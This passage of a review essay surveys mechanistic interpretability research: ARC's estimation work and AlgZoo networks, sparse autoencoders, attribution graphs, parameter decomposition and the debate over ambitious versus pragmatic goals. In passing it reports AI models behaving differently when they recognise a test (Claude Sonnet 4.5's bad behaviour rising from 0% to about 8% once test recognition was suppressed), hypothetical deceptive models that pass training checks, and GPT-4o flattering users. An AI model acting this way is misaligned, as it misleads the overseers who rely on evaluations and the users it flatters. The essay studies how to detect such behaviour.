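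The method also gave encouraging results on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step so that it output 1 only if a value exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,700 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

These savings are in arithmetic operations. In the current software, a small share of those operations takes up most of the running time, which Wu and colleagues expect further engineering to fix. A more serious limit is that a random network has no learned structure to explain, so π is empty and the result tests the estimator but not whether useful explanations exist. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the process was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.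 They suggest that the method may lose accuracy as soon as the weights stop being random. Very deep networks, narrow networks, trained networks and inputs from real data are all open problems.

ARC then offered prizes for better methods in a public contest. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 units. ARC and its partner AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests, expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. But according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the leading methods were mostly variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

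*predicting a network without running*, an account by the participant jamesrahenry, gives some idea of how far the formulas fell short. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value, which contestants can't normally know, and found that even this would have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, the first-phase networks were almost exactly at the point where the two approaches perform equally well, and formulas did better as networks got wider. The contest therefore doesn't refute the theorem, which is about wide networks of fixed depth. It does show that analysing the weights doesn't guarantee an advantage, even when the networks are random and everyone knows the input distribution.

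### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The best evidence about trained networks comes from some of the smallest ever studied. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of internal values after each.

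The version for two numbers has 10 weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. It compares the numbers x₀ and x₁ by calculating a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should change. There the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from the correct one. The network is wrong between the two lines, an area that covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the possible inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured error rate.

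The deduction takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to detect an error rate that low. ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where one coefficient is larger, and 22 for the two close matches. Training plausibly required about that much optimisation, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

The version for three numbers has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. An explanation that checked every region separately would already be too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than before, and they would not say the same of any larger network in the collection.

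The researchers next tried a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its 16 internal units have a clear meaning. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compare the latest number with the largest of a set that leaves one number out. This helps find the second-largest number. In 3, 9, 5, for example, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 5. They also built their own 22-unit network on this principle, and it was right 99% of the time.

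But they had explained only 5 of the trained network's 16 units. Most of the others have too many connections to separate, and the small errors in each approximation add up. The explanation is inadequate by ARC's standard, because nobody could deduce the 95.3% from it as efficiently as by sampling, though explaining five units would count as a success in many interpretability papers. ARC published the network as a challenge and said that a solution for most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough.

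People who took up the challenge have since described more of the units. For example, four units closely follow a combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. But these descriptions came from watching the network run, and they had not yet produced an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights.

### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. It thinks a full explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. A person would see only the result, such as a probability of catastrophe. *AlgZoo* accepts that the word "interpretability" may not fit this programme.

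This drops the requirement that a person can use the description itself, but the description may still be useful. An engineer who wants to know how often a system fails could use a reliable number without reading the reasoning behind it. However, the number doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. The engineer could ask narrower questions, such as how often the system fails on inputs that begin with a particular sequence, but would have to think of those questions first.

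A mechanistic estimate of a function's average output can also be good when we know nothing about its individual outputs. For a pseudorandom function, the sensible estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, and this is almost certainly close. Under surprise accounting, too, there is nothing further to explain once we have said that the outputs look random.

### Whether anyone could find them

ARC has a second version of its principle because an explanation is useful only if it can be found. Under this version, every training procedure has an explaining procedure that runs alongside it, tracks the weights as they change and builds up π in about the same time. If so, training and explaining a network would take roughly twice as much compute as training it alone.

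Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, separates these claims in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, because when a calculation surprised mathematicians and physicists, they nearly always found an explanation eventually. He thinks it less than 50% likely that explaining such behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians both found and explained their puzzles by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can also be used to find explanations of what it finds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

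The 432-weight network is some evidence against this hope. Ordinary training found it easily, but experienced researchers worked on it at length without adequately explaining it. However, they worked largely by hand, and the hope is for an automatic search, which nobody has yet built for trained networks of any size. The historical argument isn't very strong either, because mathematicians choose which puzzles to work on and write most about the ones they solve.

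A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 raised the separate concern that some facts have no explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" only because the two words occur together in its training text. An explanation must take some facts of this kind as given. But if it may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, a deceptive model would pass the test, since its good behaviour during training would never need explaining. The researcher saw no principled way to decide which facts to take as given, or how much of a limited explanation to devote to each fact.

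ARC responded in 2026 with a more ambitious requirement that everything inside a purely computational system be explained, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. An explanation may assume only facts about outside data, preferably simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". It can't assume that a particular model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. There is also no need to divide the explanation among separate facts, because a single π describes the whole network and the estimator uses its computing time on whatever detail is left.

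The reply is clearer than what it replaced, and it makes failure easier to recognise. But most of the difficulty is now in the part that ARC has not solved for a network with 432 weights. According to Wu and colleagues, the claim implies that someone should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play. Language models add another problem, because nobody can write down the distribution of real text. ARC has put off most of that work until it can explain networks whose inputs are fully specified.

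## How much of a large language model's behaviour has been described

ARC's researchers have not adequately explained a network with 432 weights. Large language models have billions, and most people who study them accept far less exact descriptions that a person can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour usually requires a far more complete description than the other goals do.

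Researchers have to break a network into parts before they can say what each part does. Individual units make poor parts because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular and some must overlap, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

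### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation x, which is a list of numbers from one layer, as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction, and the m directions together form a dictionary. The strengths z are zero or positive, and an encoder calculates them from x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

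‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of equal length, 120° apart. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0, 2, 0 and 1, 3, 1 produce the same activation. The strengths total 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which has a single active feature. That is the right choice if the true features are rarely active together. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

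Once the dictionary is ready, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it. Early dictionaries included features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

Dictionaries of features do not give a shorter description of a model than its list of weights. Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries of 73,728 features for single layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Each activation in these layers has 2,304 numbers, and each feature needs 2,304 numbers for its encoder and another 2,304 for its direction, so one dictionary contains about 340 million numbers. Dictionaries for all 26 layers would contain about 8.8 billion, more than three times the number of weights in the model. A reader needs only the labels, but at 15 words each, the labels for one layer would run to 1.1 million words. The case for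 dictionaries is that nobody has to read all of this at once, since only 80 to 320 features, depending on the settings, were active at a time on average in these experiments.

### What the rewriting loses

To test a dictionary, researchers run the model, replace an activation x with the dictionary's reconstruction x̂, and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. The usual score, called loss recovered, compares this rise with the rise from replacing x with zeros. If zeros raised the loss by 8 nats and the reconstruction raised it by 0.16, the dictionary would have recovered 98% of the loss.

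A high score on this scale can still leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between AI safety researchers, one participant pointed out that even GPT-2 small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance by this kind of measure, because so much of predicting text is basic grammar. The same participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from simple word statistics upwards, would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could omit everything that made GPT-4 a safety concern.

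Another participant replied that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 mainly because it is right in a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 is wrong, so one might understand those places without explaining 99% of everything. This participant also attributed part of the shortfall to the test, because replacing any internal value puts a model into states it never normally enters. That may well be true, but then one can't tell from a low score whether the test is flawed or a mechanism is missing.

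Explanations of single components fell well below 98%. The participants guessed that the rule "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" accounts for perhaps 10% to 20% of what induction heads contribute. One attention head in GPT-2 small makes the model less likely to repeat a word. Researchers could explain 77% of its effect with a loose description and 30% to 40% with a more specific one.

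Larger dictionaries and better training methods have since reduced the errors but not eliminated them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the remaining error as significant, with no sign of going away. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce this error in sparse autoencoders, and concluded that nobody knew how to interpret it as a measure of progress. A perfect reconstruction would be valuable but is unrealistic, and there is no agreed way to tell what a smaller error makes possible.

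### Whether the features belong to the model

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong parts. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth kind, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, found 99.9% of the true directions.

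They then made some directions much more common than others, as seems to be the case for features in real text. All four kinds explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions found were among the most common. The dictionary is therefore most likely to be missing the directions that someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would need.

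Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether two dictionaries of features agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible, then counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For a layer of Pythia with 160 million parameters, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For a layer of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%.

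Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, so a researcher with only one dictionary would miss some interpretable features. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its nearest partner in a second dictionary responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

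Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that they are correct either. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries agreed with one another less than those trained with the older penalty, yet TopK dictionaries recovered the most true features in the simulation. The older kind may make the same mistakes every time, or real activations may differ from the simulated ones.

Readable labels are weak evidence too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature and then tried to pick out, from the label alone, the words that activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, it did about as well for the random copies as for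 the trained models. Its accuracy fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

This is probably because a random network still treats different words differently. A feature that responds to the word "dog" is easy to label whether or not the network has learned anything about dogs. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract content. In the random copies, features still responded to only one or a few words. The trained features may therefore be meaningful, but a good label score isn't evidence of it.

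Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison within real trained models. They fixed either the directions or the encoder at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These handicapped dictionaries did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Success of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
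| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They suggest that training a dictionary may be lazy in the same sense as training a network, meaning that the error falls while the directions stay close to where they started. But each restricted dictionary still learned something. With thousands of dimensions, a direction can keep the required similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and also reach 0.6 with an unrelated direction. The comparison therefore shows only that the standard tests barely detect what training adds, not that training adds nothing.

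The most practical test of a label is whether it helps to predict what happens when someone changes the feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from Anthropic, describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned green as a colour code in computer programs, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

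Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one in each group affected a particular answer. They asked a Claude model to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Labelling features from the passages alone is the standard method, and here it did little better than guessing, though ten groups are too few for a firm conclusion and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart.

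### Tracing one answer

A dictionary lists the features that can be active in a layer, but not how one feature leads to another. Attribution graphs are meant to show these connections for one prompt at a time. To build them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the computation of a model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the feed-forward layers with these features gives a replacement model, whose parts are easier to label.

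For a given prompt, the researchers then hold the attention patterns at their original values and add terms to correct the features' errors. This makes one feature's effect on another equal to the source feature's activity times the weight connecting them. Each feature's input is the sum of these products, which become the arrows of the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, using 30 million features. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to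 Austin also contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not predict Sacramento. Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is less informative, because the procedure guarantees that some features in early layers respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's answers.

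The method can also reveal mechanisms that nobody had proposed. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model sometimes planned its rhymes in advance, though they had expected it to improvise them. When it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

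These are among the clearest descriptions available of a large model's workings, but they cover very little of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the explanations capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The replacement model is also not very close to the original. Using an 18-layer test model and 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues found that the two had the same top choice for the next token 50% of the time, on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens lowers this figure and leaving out the original model's mistakes may raise it, so it doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text. With the correction terms, which nobody can label,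 a graph matches the original model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the mechanism is right.

Graphs for short prompts can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20% and still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A person then groups similar features by hand. The simple story about Dallas, Texas and Austin is the result of this process. When the method works, an experienced reader can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the tests. Although quick for a research project, this is slow for a system that answers millions of prompts.

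A graph can also reach the right output through steps the model doesn't use. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a toy network with known logic, in which the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct links and still matched the network's outputs. The penalty on active features encouraged this, because skipping the intermediate steps uses fewer features. If the same thing happens in Claude, the direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful than the path through Texas, because the error hides steps rather than inventing them. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

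Researchers have extended the method since March 2025. The original graphs show what information moves between words but not why it moves, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains the attention patterns in terms of features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations replicated and extended the tracing work. By spring 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offered tracing that includes attention.

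Anthropic has also tried to avoid labels altogether. In May 2026 its *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported that researchers had trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. Descriptions in this form would be much easier to use, but the translator is itself a large network, and someone has to check that its sentences are true. In July another Anthropic paper reported that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. If that is right, even an accurate translation of what the model can report would leave out most of what it computes.

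### Splitting the weights, or removing most of them

Dictionaries and graphs both describe activations, and both leave an unexplained remainder. Lucius Bushnaq, who argued in 2023 that networks must have short descriptions, has since helped to develop a method that looks for one in the weights. Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition in January 2025. It writes the complete list of weights θ as a sum of components,

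θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P꜀.

The components should add up to the original weights. For any one input, the network should give nearly the same output with only a few components present. Each component should also be simple, which in practice means its tables of weights have low rank. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns normally takes a million numbers to write down, but a rank-one table of the same size takes only 2,000, one for each row and one for each column.

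If a network could both add numbers and name capitals, a good decomposition would put the two skills in different components, and the network would still add correctly without the component for capitals. The method looks for the shortest description of the parts of the network that each input uses. A later version, published by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey in 2025, uses rank-one components. It randomly weakens the components that an input supposedly doesn't need, to check that the output stays the same.

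This method comes closer than a dictionary to what Bushnaq said should exist, because it measures description length directly and describes the computation itself. However, the 2025 papers tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. A component with a short numerical description still needs an explanation in words, as a dictionary feature does.

In November 2025, OpenAI's interpretability team presented weight-sparse transformers, which are meant to be easier to interpret. The team trains them with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each unit connects to only a few others and researchers have fewer paths to follow. These networks predict text less well than ordinary networks of the same size.

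Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of that team, compares the results with a well-known 2022 circuit for completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the feed-forward layers. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and units are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. The circuits also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text, not just over text from the task.

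The comparison somewhat favours the new method, as Gao partly acknowledges, because OpenAI built these models to be understandable, whereas GPT-2 was an ordinary model. Units picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. Gao doesn't expect the method to scale to the largest models, but hopes to build a fully understandable model about as good as GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from 2018, and to learn from it what to look for in bigger ones. Gao also thinks it may be possible to link a sparse model to part of an existing model, which would make the results relevant to systems that people use.

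### Full explanations or useful ones

Results like these have led researchers to disagree about what to aim for. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team run by Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses a practical problem in AI safety, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he hoped to detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and fill the gaps with other techniques.

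DeepMind's favourite example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single direction.

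This is a success for partial understanding, but it still relies on describing the direction as a representation of whether the model treats a situation as a test. If subtracting the direction also disrupted something else, the 8% could be partly a side effect. DeepMind says that ruling this out is a core difficulty.

Practical tasks also changed the team's view of its earlier work. It had predicted that detectors built from a few readable features would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Dictionaries were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model represents that it knows facts about a person. The team therefore made dictionaries a lower priority, though it did not call them useless. Others still develop them, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that averages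 over a whole turn of conversation.

Gao defends the more ambitious aim by comparing it to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values and guess at the fault, or use a debugger that shows the program's whole state. Simple tests of behaviour are like the printed values, and may not distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only for now. Gao also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works.

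One strict test of written explanations would replace a model's activations with values simulated from them and require the model to perform as well as before. Gao reports that every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. By the strictest standard of fidelity, then, nobody has described any of a large model's behaviour. Gao finds the zero scores encouraging, because a field can measure its progress against demanding tests it hasn't yet passed.

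A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the aim makes sense, because the world is very detailed and an AI system inherits too much of that detail for anyone to hold a full explanation in mind. The same problem arises if a person only has to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. To be sure of the answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes it, which would again require going through all the detail. If good but uncertain answers are enough, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. Even those answers are hard to get in practice, because some parts of a network cancel the effects of others, and when an experimenter removes one part, others can compensate.

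The argument is strong against certainty but weaker against Gao's actual programme. A sparse model whose circuits a person can check in a day would allow better answers than a steering direction does, even if those answers weren't certain. The commenter supports most of the research and objects mainly to the goal.

Some people object to the pragmatic side for the opposite reason. In the Alignment Forum discussion of DeepMind's post, a critic argues that requiring every project to prove useful within ten years would have ruled out the work of Newton and Darwin, who could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another participant replies that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind allows for curiosity-driven work but recommends that researchers spend only about two weeks on it before looking for a task that can test their findings. Two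 weeks would probably have been too short for the work on modular addition.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the whole approach. They regard large networks as complex systems, like the weather or a living body, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few interacting parts. They argue that a model that takes up terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of well-funded work have produced little that engineers can use. They would first study large-scale patterns in a model's representations, and look at smaller parts only as needed. Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021, later called DeepMind's change of course entirely foreseeable.

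Their point about size agrees with Lillicrap and Kording's, and the million words of labels for one layer of a small model support it. A single behaviour, such as finding a state's capital, could still have a short account. Their alternative is also close to what the pragmatists do, since the direction Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a large-scale pattern of this kind. The main remaining disagreement is whether searching for small mechanisms deserves much of the field's effort.

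Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to several sceptical views, including the claim that explanations must become useless as models grow. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. Researchers can run cleaner experiments on a network than on a cell, but having exact records of a system doesn't guarantee that they can describe it briefly.

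Potts is more persuasive against the charge that interpretability has never improved anything. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a rival type of language model. But Potts concedes that interpretability has no success story in safety yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix the problem. Later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a partial answer, though it involved very little explanation.

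Potts, if asked to stake a career on judging whether a model was safe, would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would fund interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail. Lindsey and colleagues are also cautious about using their own graphs in a safety case. If they searched a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, they would count this as only very modest evidence of safety, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.
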